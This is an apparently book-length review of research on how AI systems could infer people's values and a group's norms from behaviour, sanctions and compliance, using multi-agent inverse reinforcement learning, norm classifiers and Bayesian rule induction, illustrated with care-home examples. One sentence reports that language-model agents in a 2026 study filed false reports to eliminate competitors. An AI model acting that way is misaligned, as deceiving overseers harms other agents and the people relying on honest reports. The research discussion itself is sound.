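Villin and Dimitrakakis offer two Bayesian methods. Both start from a prior (a probability for each possible set of rewards and altruism levels) and update it with the observed behaviour. The direct method computes the quantal response equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and checks how likely the observed actions would be under it. This is slow and depends on people playing that equilibrium.

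The policy-first method first estimates each group's behaviour as the probability of each action in each situation. It then favours rewards under which this behaviour would be nearly optimal. To judge this, one version measures how much a member could gain by switching to their best strategy. The other compares each member's behaviour with a noisy best response to the others, which takes much less computation.

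The researchers tested both methods on randomly generated games with 512 states and 5 actions. Four simulated agents played in groups of three, and each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps. They also tested two earlier methods. MA-AIRL, from 2019, trains agents to imitate the recordings until a second program can't tell the agents' behaviour from the recorded behaviour. MAMQL, from *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), learns a separate reward function for each agent by averaging over what the others do. These two earlier methods received the true β and the altruism formula, but recordings of only one group. The table gives the errors in estimating λ, scaled so that random guessing would score 1.

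| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, noisy response | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-first, best strategy | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

Seeing several groups made a large difference to the policy-first method, but the direct method did well with only one. This is surprising because, in theory, a single group leaves the rewards ambiguous. The prior probably explains much of this, because it favours some of the rewards that fit the behaviour over others. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over rewards nearly flat, their estimates of intrinsic rewards became no better than guesses. The simulated agents also played exactly the kind of equilibrium that the direct method assumes, which real people may not do. Nobody knows the right prior for real people either.

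The direct method was less robust in four-player games, where its estimates got worse as the number of recordings grew. It was also slower, taking about 6,200 seconds on the three-player games, compared with 384 for the best policy-first version. In the four-player games, inferring altruism from one group was very hard, and using five groups helped a lot. Adding more groups did not always help, because each one then supplied fewer recordings.

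The second test used a kitchen based on *Overcooked*, with three simulated chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef wanted to deliver soup, another wanted to cook it, and the third wanted to do both. All had a λ between −0.25 and 0, so they were selfish or mildly hostile. The policy-first method's altruism error was 0.008 when given data from all three pairs, but 0.076 when given data from only one. MAMQL, also given data from one pair, had an error of 0.080, so most of the improvement over MAMQL came from regrouping the chefs.

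The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose λ they could set to any value. They compared how the remaining chef fared with this partner and with one that knew everyone's true rewards. The error was 0.025 for the policy-first method with three pairs, 0.330 for the same method with one pair and 0.450 for MAMQL. When they raised the λ of the partner built with MAMQL, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse, because the partner was helping with something the chef didn't want.

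This is good evidence that an AI can learn from unkind people how to be kind to them, provided it separates their wants from their attitudes toward others. But Villin and Dimitrakakis tested only simulated agents that followed their altruism formula exactly, so they still need to show that the formula describes people. The soup study with White and Latino participants could not separate wants from attitudes, because everyone in Round 1 played with the same scripted partner.

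### What people know about each other

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) presents an earlier method for colleagues who have just met and don't know each other's intrinsic rewards. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for working out what other people think and want. The method starts with a list of baseline profiles, which are reward functions that a teammate might plausibly have. It goes through the recording and updates the probability of each profile after every action, as a teammate might have done at the time. Then it infers each person's rewards separately, assuming they were responding to what they believed about the other.

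Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rescue in which a Medic and an Explorer had to evacuate each victim together. The results depended heavily on the profiles. When the profiles had each agent believing that its teammate's goals were the opposite of its real ones, the estimates never settled. With more sensible profiles they settled, but not always on the right answer. The Explorer's true weight on going to a teammate who called for help was 0.25. The method estimated 0.26 with a list of profiles that left out the teammate's true goals, and 0.62 with a list that included them. Both estimates reproduced the Explorer's overall behaviour about as well as rerunning the simulation with the true rewards did. The two lists would therefore have led an observer to quite different conclusions about the Explorer's concern for others from the same behaviour, though with only 16 short recordings,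 some of this may be chance.

The designers also built their profiles by varying rewards they already knew. With a real team, they would have to guess the rewards. Wu and colleagues suggest adding the rewards learned in each round to the list for the next round.

People may also judge what others want by what they want themselves. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built agents that learn a model of their own reward and use it to estimate how well others are doing. In three games that reward selfishness in the short run, the best of these agents earned more as a group than purely self-interested learners. The agents' estimates were reasonable because all the agents in the main experiments wanted the same things. But a chef who loves delivering soup and wrongly assumes that her colleague does too might keep the counter clear for him when he would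 rather have the stove. An observer who assumed that the chef knew her colleague's wishes would underestimate her altruism.

A single λ also can't represent some forms of concern for others. One of the preferences that Mohamed and colleagues study is inequity aversion, a dislike of having more or less than others. Suppose somebody loses 0.4 points for every point by which they are better off than a colleague. Fetching the towel narrows the gap by 3, which is worth 1.2 to them and leaves the same 0.2 as before after subtracting the effort. If they are already worse off than the colleague, fetching the towel widens the gap, so they probably won't do it. Fitting the altruism model to their behaviour would therefore make them look generous with some colleagues and spiteful with others, although their preferences never changed.

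Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, look for rewards that are compatible with the observed behaviour and don't claim to have found the true ones. Their method separates preferences from beliefs about others, but it assumes those beliefs match what the others actually do. They applied it to five pairs of mice that got a reward only when both went to the same zone. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. Followers' inferred rewards rose strongly when they were close to their partner, while leaders' inferred rewards depended mostly on their own location.

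The followers may have stayed close because that was how they got their reward, rather than because they like company. This explanation can't be ruled out because the researchers limited the possible rewards to the position of each mouse and the distance between them. They included no separate term for whether both mice had reached the same zone.

People's concern for others can vary more than any of these models allow. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) analyses 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games, where contributing money helps the group but costs the contributor. The method allows each player to switch between a cooperative and a selfish reward function. About 21% of the players switched often, in some games in nearly half of all rounds. A single λ would make such a person look moderately altruistic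 throughout. Frequent switchers made up 41% of players in games of 7 rounds, 10% in games of 20 and none in games of 30, so many of the players in short games may still have been experimenting.

Hausladen and colleagues see this switching as a distinct way of playing. But somebody who didn't understand the game and chose at random would also switch about half the time. Economists still disagree about how much cooperation in these games comes from concern for others and how much from confusion.

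### What a group can share

A group can share a value in the sense that the same term appears in each member's reward function. For example, every carer may count a resident's distress as a loss, whoever else is on duty. Members can also put the same weight on one another's interests while wanting different things for themselves. Or they may share only an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that each has reason to keep up as long as the others do.

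The simulated kitchen shows how easy it is to confuse concern for others with self-interest. One chef wants to cook and the other wants to deliver, and neither values feeding people. Because each needs the other's work to get what they want, they can make soup all day, and an observer who counted the bowls might wrongly conclude that both value feeding people. The early breakfast could be similar, with one carer enjoying the quiet and the other coming in only because the first one does. Simulated groups can even settle on an outcome that no member prefers.

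Identical reward functions don't prove that people share a value either. If a task rewards everyone for the same result, methods such as MAMQL should infer nearly the same rewards for all of them. These may reflect the rules of the task more than anything the people would care about elsewhere. If the care home paid a bonus for early starts, an observer who didn't know about it might wrongly conclude that all the staff like working in the morning. *DIML* (2026) infers the rules themselves, as a common mechanism that turns everyone's actions into payoffs.

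The difference matters when people change groups. A carer who minds about residents' distress will still mind on another ward. A carer who cares about colleagues will care about the new ones too, but may help them in different ways because they want different things. The early start, however, may disappear within a week if the new colleagues arrive at the usual time. A robot that has learned only the equilibrium will do fine until then, but afterwards it will keep starting in the kitchen at six when nobody else does. In a settled community few people change groups, so an observer needs other evidence, such as how members react when somebody departs from the pattern.

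## Learning what a group punishes

An observer can learn things from people's reactions to a broken norm that ordinary conduct doesn't reveal. If a trainee sits in a certain armchair and a senior carer tells her off, everyone in the room learns that the chair is off limits, which they might not have guessed from weeks of seeing it empty. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (preprint 2021, final version 2023), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues designed simulated agents that learn this way. Their design is called the Classifier Norm Model. Groups of these agents learned to enforce norms that made them better off, but some groups enforced a norm that none of their members would have chosen.

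### From public sanctions to a shared norm

The agents share only who sanctioned whom and in what situation. Each agent's rewards and way of choosing actions stay private. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that this suits a world where self-driving cars from competing companies share the road with human drivers. The companies may want to keep their cars' reward functions secret, and people can't publish theirs, but any driver can sanction another by honking. A car could use a shared database of honks to adapt to the driving customs of a new town.

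In the simulations, an agent sanctions another by "zapping" it with a short-range beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it, and a second zap soon afterwards takes away 10 of its points. Whenever another agent is in range, the model counts a zap as disapproval and anything else as approval. This gives the agents plenty of data, but counting the absence of a zap as approval is a strong assumption, since a carer who sees the trainee in the armchair and says nothing may be busy.

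Each agent has its own classifier, a neural network that takes the image an agent saw just before it had a chance to zap and outputs *p*, the probability that it would do so. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/*M*) × Σ [*z* log *p* + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *M* is the number of chances to zap, and *z* is 1 if the agent took the chance and 0 if it didn't. When *p* is 0.9, a chance adds 0.11 to the sum if the agent took it and 2.3 if it didn't, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. For situations that look alike, the loss is lowest when *p* equals the fraction that ended in a zap.

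In the actual training, however, the researchers gave zaps and missed chances equal total weight, presumably because zaps were much rarer. With this weighting, *p* passes 0.5 whenever agents zap in a situation more often than average. Suppose agents take 2% of all their chances to zap, but 3% when the target is grey. The classifier will label grey agents as disapproved of, even though the others pass up 97% of their chances to zap them.

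The classifier influences behaviour through an extra reward. An agent gets a bonus α for zapping when *p* is at least 0.5 and a penalty β for zapping when *p* is lower. Vinitsky and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 0.4 in one game, and α to 1 and β to 2 in another. An ordinary piece of food was worth 1 point in both games. Agents get no bonus for obeying the norm themselves, but they learn to obey it because others zap them when they don't.

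A weak tendency can therefore grow into a norm. If the agents happen to zap grey targets slightly more often than other targets, the classifiers learn this, and the bonus encourages more zapping of grey targets, which strengthens the pattern. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this a "runaway bandwagon effect".

### Planting berries and cleaning a river

In the first game, 16 agents live among 384 berry patches and can replant any patch as red, green or blue. Berries of a colour grow faster when more of the field has that colour, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Agreeing on which one is hard because half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 points only for green. All the agents would also rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so the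 others can see what it has been doing.

In the second game, the agents eat apples, which grow well only if the group cleans up one of two kinds of river pollution and leaves the other. Cleaning both equally doesn't help. Here too the agents have to agree on what to do and then get enough of them to do it.

The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the river game 10 times, and compared the results with those of agents that used the same learning algorithm without the classifier's bonus. With the bonus, the most common berry colour filled more than half the field on average, and the river cleaners concentrated on one kind of pollution. Average collective return (the agents' total reward minus what they lost to zaps) rose in both games, though individual runs varied widely.

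The agents achieved this by changing whom they zapped. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the river game. Once a berry colour dominated, the agents were more likely to zap those who only ate, or who planted the next most common colour, than those who planted the dominant one.

Vinitsky and colleagues normally stop training the classifier partway through, then keep training the agents with the classifier fixed. When they let it keep learning in the river game, collective return rose sharply and then fell. They offer two possible explanations. Agents that are still exploring may keep zapping hard workers at random after most of the free-riding has stopped, so the classifier learns to treat work as punishable. Or the classifier may forget what it learned earlier, because once nobody free-rides it gets no more examples of free-riders being punished.

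Fixing the classifier avoids this, but it leaves the agents unable to notice when a group's norms change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots that are slow to discard outdated norms may help those norms persist. If the household decided that anybody could use the armchair, a robot with a fixed classifier would keep objecting. The robot needs some way to tell a norm that people have dropped from one they follow so well that nobody has to enforce it, since the record contains no punishments in either case.

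In the river game, agents that learned only from zaps they had witnessed did better than agents without the bonus, but worse than agents that saw every zap through the public record. A care robot would usually be limited to what it witnessed, since it can't be in every room. Setting both α and β to 0.9 lowered the collective return only slightly.

### The blue berries

None of the agents in the berry game has a taste for blue, yet some runs settled on a mostly blue field. This can happen by chance if the agents plant a lot of blue early and zap those who don't plant at all. The classifiers then label blue planters as approved, the agents enforce this on one another, and planting blue becomes the norm.

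The rules of the game help explain why such a norm can last. A patch grows at a rate proportional to the share of the field that has its colour. If the shares are *r*, *g* and *b*, the total harvest is proportional to *r*² + *g*² + *b*², which is 1 for a field of one colour and 1/3 for an even mix of three. The table shows this harvest multiplied by the average points per berry, calculated as if all the agents ate equally often and spent no time planting or zapping.

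| Field | Harvest | Points per berry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All red, or all green | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half red, half green, each agent eating its favourite | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Even mix of three, eaten at random | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 |

A blue field gives the agents more than twice as much as an even mix, so they benefit from the norm. But a red field would give half of them twice as much again, and the other half would lose nothing once the replanting was over. No single agent can turn the field red, because a few red patches in a blue field hardly grow and the other agents zap whoever plants them.

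A newcomer trained on this group's sanctions would plant blue and zap agents that planted red. It would have learned the norm correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the group values blue berries. The norm serves something all the agents want, because they get more to eat if they share the planting and stick to one colour, but the choice of blue is an accident. The newcomer could not tell the useful part of the norm from the accidental part using only the record of zaps.

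A care home could end up in the same position. Suppose half the residents would most like dinner at six and half at seven, but the carers reprimand anyone who isn't at the table by five. A robot that learned from the reprimands would bring people to the table by five, as a new member of staff should. But if the manager asked when the residents would like to eat, the robot would be wrong to say five.

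A shared norm is therefore not the same as a shared value, even when everyone in the group helps enforce it. An agent that needs to know the group's values has to learn them from another source. In the berry game, a researcher could offer an agent a red berry and a blue one and see which it eats.

### Rules with no purpose

The choice of blue was accidental, but the norm around it still helped feed the group. Other norms directly benefit no one, and Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these "silly rules". They define a rule as important if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, as with a dress code. They stress that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

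The main example comes from ethnographers' work with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used 9, because they shot most of their game with shotguns. An IRL system that worked out what makes an arrow fly might leave out the smoked feathers. But the villagers mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the village. How people treat him is the best evidence that these details are compulsory.

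Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that groups put effort into enforcing such rules because this gives people information about whether others will enforce the rules that matter. In their simulation, 100 agents meet in pairs. In each pair, one agent is the potential victim of a rule-breaker and the other is a bystander, who either always punishes or never does. When an important rule is at stake, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

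Suppose 60% of bystanders are punishers, but the agents aren't sure of this. Their starting estimate is 60%, with the weight of only two observations. After an agent meets one bystander who doesn't punish, its estimate falls from 1.2/2 to 1.2/3, or 40%, which might be enough to make it leave. If nine in ten interactions concern silly rules, though, the agent can watch many more bystanders while risking very little. If six of the first ten it observes are punishers, its estimate will be 7.2/12, which is still 60%, and one more bystander who doesn't punish would lower it only to about 55%.

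In the simulations, punishers gave up a small amount of payoff in each interaction to signal that they would punish. When this amount was low, about 75% of the groups with nine silly interactions in ten survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% of the agents were punishers, which made leaving the right choice, the groups with many silly rules also broke up sooner.

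The benefit of silly rules depends on punishers losing few points when they signal. If each signal takes 0.02 points from a punisher, the punisher loses 0.2 points over ten interactions. The one important interaction among them is worth only 0.1 points on average, even when 60% of members are punishers. Groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when each signal took this many points.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, tested another explanation, that silly rules give agents practice at punishing. In their game, eight agents at a time collect berries of 24 colours for 4 points each. One colour is poisonous. An agent that eats a poisonous berry starts getting only 1 point per berry 100 steps later. By then it has eaten so many others that it can't easily tell which one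 did the harm.

The agents also have a beam that takes 20 points from its user and 35 from its target. In two of the three versions of the game, eating a taboo berry marks the eater in a colour that only the others can see. An agent that hits a marked target earns 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only in the versions where it was taboo, and they learned faster when a harmless berry was taboo as well.

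Köster and colleagues compared 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with two, dividing training into ten stages. The populations with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth stages, although the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The advantage disappeared by the end of training, when the agents had already learned to punish and had little more to learn from the harmless taboo.

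The researchers think this happens because enforcement is a general skill, whereas agents have to learn to comply with each rule separately. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same movements whatever it ate. An extra taboo gives the agents more offenders to practise on, so they soon punish faster and more reliably. This makes it easier for each agent to learn which berries bring punishment.

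The evidence for this explanation is fairly good. Among the populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). In the populations with two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have been chance, perhaps because nearly all of them punished a lot early on. An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found that the silly rule tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify or when more agents played at once. It also found that some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, which didn't happen with two taboos.

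But the experiment shows the value of practice, which a second useful rule would presumably also have provided, without putting harmless food off limits. The researchers also chose the taboos themselves and gave the agents large rewards for enforcing them. They acknowledge that the experiment therefore doesn't explain how such rules arise, and that a benefit to the group doesn't prove that human societies developed silly rules for this reason.

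One of their tests put trained agents alone in an empty room with a single berry. Agents that had grown up with the silly rule avoided the harmless taboo berry even with nobody around to punish them. This matters for anyone trying to infer values from private choices. Offering food in private would probably reveal a preference for red over blue, but with these agents it would have suggested a dislike that came entirely from past punishment.

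Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes that a machine could make if it didn't distinguish silly rules from important ones. It might expect both kinds to vary equally from place to place, even though silly rules can differ for no reason, while important ones usually differ for a reason. It might also assume that people care equally about every rule they enforce. This assumption is harmless on an ordinary day, but if a resident fell on the far side of the common room, the machine might avoid the quickest route to them because it passed in front of the television.

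### Whose disapproval the record contains

Sanctions can enforce prejudice as easily as cooperation. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for social scientists, because real societies have such norms too. But it is a serious drawback in an agent meant to work among people.

The berry game shows how easily this could happen. The classifier's only input is an image, in which the main clue is the target's colour. In the game, that colour reflects what the agent last planted, but the same network could learn just as easily to punish a colour that agents were born with. Even in the original game, hard workers who had stopped to eat looked like free-riders, so agents learned to replant berries rapidly to avoid being mistaken for one. The designers removed this behaviour by letting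 agents keep their colour for longer when one kind of berry dominated the field.

Unfair norms can also arise without hostility. *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes simulated traders who differ in their skills but earn rewards only if others can predict what they will do. Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* that the need to coordinate can be enough to pass stereotypes from one generation of learning agents to the next. A newcomer who learned from such a group would also pick up its stereotypes.

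A record of sanctions also leaves out the people who can't punish. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents all have the same beam, but in a care home the head nurse can reprimand anyone, while some residents can no longer speak. Suppose 2% of all chances to object end in a reprimand, but trainees who sit down during quiet hours get one 5% of the time, always from the same nurse. Because 5% is above the 2% average, a classifier trained with the weighting described earlier would label sitting down as something the group disapproves of, even though nobody reprimanded the trainees 19 times out of 20. Other agents would then get a bonus for punishing it too, and one nurse's preference could become a norm for the whole group. The researchers did not test groups with unequal power, but this follows from how they trained the classifier.

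Some sanctions don't reflect a considered view. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that people are often unfriendly towards behaviour merely because it is unfamiliar, and cites experiments in which angry people punished more than happy ones. Other sanctions are self-serving. The agents in the berry game sometimes had reason to zap a neighbour to get to a berry first, and Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that badly behaved language-model agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. Groups also have different rules about how to punish, known as metanorms, and *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that these vary substantially across societies. A robot used to a home where carers speak up about everything might mistake silence in a more reserved home for approval.

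These are good reasons not to treat a record of sanctions as a statement of what a group values, but a newcomer still needs to know what will get it into trouble, even where the norm is unfair. It can learn the group's norms without helping to enforce them. Vinitsky and colleagues' design separates the prediction from the bonus, and they ran a version in which the classifier kept learning from the group without affecting anyone's behaviour. A care robot could use its classifier to avoid giving offence and leave reprimands to people.

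Even this restraint might be risky. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if many machines joined a human group and ignored its silly rules. People would have fewer chances to see whether others enforce the rules, and might become less confident that anyone would enforce the important ones. Nobody has tested this with people, and for now it seems a smaller risk than having machines punish people based on one nurse's preferences.

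### Later designs

Several later projects change who sanctions whom, or what counts as a sanction. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), sanctions depend on the roles of both people involved, such as farmer or soldier. The norm is a table of the rewards and punishments that a person in each role should give to a person in every other role. The simulation repeatedly makes small random changes to the table and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff, with a penalty for having many rules. Under the resulting norms, people paid others to take on necessary but badly paid roles, and their groups earned more than groups of selfish or altruistic individuals.

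A table like this could represent the rule that only the head nurse may interrupt the news. But the individuals in the model can't choose whether to sanction, and those with no recent earnings can't reward anyone, even if the norm requires it. Yaman and colleagues also point out that a group with the right sanctions can train its members to do anything, useful or not.

Other researchers have changed the agents' goals. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, mix agents with different moral rewards, such as rewards for equality, kindness or aggression, and find that some kinds of agent can steer selfish ones towards cooperation. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) builds into its agents the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to whoever is worst off. These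 agents developed more widely used norms of helping one another, such as throwing berries to others. In the paper, a norm counts as established once more than 90% of the population adopts it, a standard that the blue berries could also meet. The fairness came from the designers' principle, not from the group's sanctions.

Agents built on language models can learn from sanctions expressed in words. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction as something that turns an action from the more likely choice into the less likely one for anyone who observes the sanction or hears about it. Agents in *Normative Modules* (2024) can learn from criticism which of a community's authorities its members follow. But Li and colleagues found that recent language models often infer nonexistent rules from public sanctions.

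Another disadvantage of a classifier like the one in the berry game is that nobody can read what it has learned. It can predict that the group will object to a grey agent, but it doesn't show what the rule is, and it doesn't work where the colours are different. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) has agents infer norms as explicit rules instead. Some of the rules that arose in its simulations were as arbitrary as the one about blue berries, such as not moving while facing east, but a person can read such a rule and see that it is pointless.

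## Inferring a community's rules from compliance and violation

An observer can learn a rule without seeing anyone punished, because people who keep passing up something they want may be obeying a rule against taking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn norms this way. A newcomer picked up most of a small community's norms within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error need millions. It learned this fast partly because it started with a list of possible rules and the assumption that everybody follows the same ones.

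### Rules with conditions

The framework, called a norm-augmented Markov game, extends an ordinary Markov game with a set of possible norms, each agent's beliefs about which of them the community follows, and a penalty for an agent that breaks one. A norm is a function that returns 1 if an agent's history violates the norm and 0 if it complies. The history consists of the situations the agent has been in and everything it has done so far, so a norm can represent a deadline or a place in a queue.

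An agent in this game tries to maximise

own reward − Σ (belief in norm × cost of breaking it × 1 if the action breaks it, otherwise 0)

Suppose an apple is worth 1 point and the penalty for breaking the norm against taking it is 2 points. An agent that gives the norm a probability of 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.6 points, which is less than the apple is worth, so it takes the apple. At a probability of 0.6, the expected penalty is 1.2 points, so the agent leaves the apple alone. With many possible norms this calculation becomes unmanageable, so the agents in the experiments use shortcuts. Some obey every norm they consider at least 95% likely. Others choose norms to obey at random, in proportion to how likely they consider each one, and choose again every 10 or 15 steps.

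The game combines parts of several games from DeepMind's Melting Pot collection. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when there are more of them nearby, and more slowly as a river fills with dirt. Each agent has a marked piece of land and one of three appearances, which stand for the roles of cleaner, farmer and "egalitarian". Agents can walk onto any land, so an agent owns its land only to the extent that the others follow a rule about it.

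A prohibition consists of an action and the circumstances that rule it out. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The researchers generated 68 possible rules by combining such conditions, of which these are typical:

| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scarcity | If a cell holds an apple and there are fewer than 3 apples around it, don't move there |
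| Territory | If a cell holds an apple and isn't your property, don't move there |
| Role | If the river is more than 30% dirty and you look like a cleaner, clean it |
| Role and payment | If you look like a farmer and haven't paid anyone for more than 10 steps, pay someone |

This is a very direct way to represent custom and division of labour, because anyone can read off the list who owes what. But although the format allows prohibitions that depend on role, every prohibition on the list applies to everyone. The newcomer therefore could not have learned a rule like the one that lets the head nurse switch off the television but forbids trainees to do so.

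### From ten apples to a rule

The newcomer starts by giving each rule on the list a probability of 0.05. After every action it sees, it updates this with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the action if the norm holds / chance of the action if it doesn't)

Take the norm "do not take apples from another's land". Suppose that agents who could take such an apple leave it alone 95% of the time if the norm holds and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The odds that the norm holds start at 1 to 19, and each abstention multiplies them by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After five abstentions they are about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 0.57. After ten they are 32 to 1, or 0.97, and an agent that obeys norms it is at least 95% sure of begins to obey. If somebody then takes an apple, the odds are multiplied by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.76.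 Three more abstentions bring it back above 0.95.

The inference depends on how tempting the apples are. If they were so sour that people would leave 90% of them anyway, ten abstentions would raise the probability only from 0.05 to 0.08. But if the apples are tempting, the method can detect a prohibition that nobody ever breaks. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that reviews ways of identifying norms, Alcaraz (2026) points out that observers often struggle to detect such prohibitions. Li and colleagues found that watching others comply hardly improved language models' beliefs about a norm.

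In the simulations, the newcomer calculates the two chances itself from how valuable each action would be to another agent with and without the norm. It assumes that the odds of choosing an action grow exponentially with its value, as in the tea-trolley example. An agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for breaking a prohibition. In a simplified choice that ignores later rewards, an agent would leave the apple 50% of the time under the norm and 27% of the time without it. An abstention would again multiply the odds that the norm exists by about 1.9, but a violation would multiply them by about 0.7 instead of 0.1. After ten abstentions, one theft would lower the probability that the norm exists only from 0.96 to 0.95. The penalty the designers choose therefore strongly affects how much a single violation counts.

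The same calculation shows why it helps to consider rules that depend on a person's role. In the earlier example, carers went round the television on nine trips and the head nurse walked straight past it on one. If the chance of going round is 0.95 under a rule and 0.5 without one, the probability of a rule for everyone is 0.63. The probability of a rule for everyone except the head nurse is 0.94, because her trip no longer counts against it. However, she may have been in a hurry that day rather than exempt from the rule.

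### Newcomers, replacements and groups without a teacher

In the first experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. The experienced agents followed five norms, including rules about scarce apples, other agents' land, cleaning and payment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times and counted a norm as learned once the newcomer's belief in it reached 0.95. By the end, the newcomer had learned 83% of the norms, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real, so it held roughly four true norms and nine false ones.

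As the newcomer watched for longer, it learned more of the norms, and a larger share of the rules it believed in were real. A quarter of the way through, it had learned only 25% of the norms, but 47% of the rules it believed in were real. That share was lowest in communities with a single norm, where it ended at 6%.

Some of the false rules were harmless, because an agent that obeyed a broader true rule would obey them anyway. For example, anyone who never takes apples from another's land also obeys eight narrower rules on the list, such as not taking them where fewer than three apples are left. The newcomer comes to believe all nine because it updates its belief in each rule separately. It can't compare whole sets of rules, because 68 rules can form about 300 quintillion sets. If it could, it would find little reason to believe the eight narrower rules, since the general rule already explains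 the behaviour.

Other mistakes could do damage. Because the agents cleaned the river regularly, nobody was ever seen moving about while it was more than 55% dirty, and newcomers inferred that moving at such times was forbidden. A robot with this belief would stand still just when somebody needed to go and clean. Newcomers also underestimated a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay cleaners. The farmer had to run after a cleaner to pay it and often failed. Newcomers took these failures as evidence against the duty, and their belief in it averaged only 0.4 at the end.

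Communities that followed all five norms earned more than communities with none, and fewer of their apple fields dried out. Most of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river. The rule about scarce apples made little difference, perhaps because saving apples for later meant eating fewer now.

The second test was whether norms survive when the members change. Six agents, two in each role, each lived for a fixed number of steps. When one died, a newcomer with a belief of 0.05 in every rule replaced it. Three of the original six knew the norms. Over three generations, the group kept the prohibition on picking scarce apples even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. It forgot all the obligations, and lifespans of 600 steps weren't enough to pass them on reliably.

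The division of labour, which the rules represent well, was the part of the culture that didn't last. One reason is that a newcomer could learn the prohibition from five others but a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. The agents also chose afresh every 10 steps which norms to obey, so they often abandoned a duty halfway. An agent with a belief of 0.8 in a duty that takes three such periods would finish it only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The rest of the time, anyone watching would see a cleaner wander off. The division of labour might have lasted longer if the agents had stuck to a duty once they had started it.

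In the last experiment, three newcomers had no experienced agent to learn from. Each gave every rule a probability of 0.05 and tried out rules at random. To measure agreement, the researchers compared two averages of the agents' beliefs. If two agents are 99% sure of a rule and the third gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 0.66 but the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is only 0.21. For the rules that became accepted, the ordinary average rose gradually and the geometric mean later rose sharply, which means that the last doubters had been convinced. The graph is good evidence that such groups can agree, but weaker evidence of how readily they do, because it follows only the five leading rules that ended above 0.95.

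The agents often agreed on pointless rules. The most frequent rules included two against moving while the river was very dirty and one that made egalitarians clean it. The paper gives the frequency of each as 0.61%, but with 13 runs this must mean a proportion of 0.61, or 8 runs. The rule against moving while facing east emerged in 6 runs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the pointless rules to the built-in penalty for breaking a norm, which keeps any rule going once agents believe in it. Each agent also assumes that the others already know the norms, which probably contributes. That assumption is reasonable when it is true, but when all the agents are newcomers and one tries standing still, the others take it to be following a norm.

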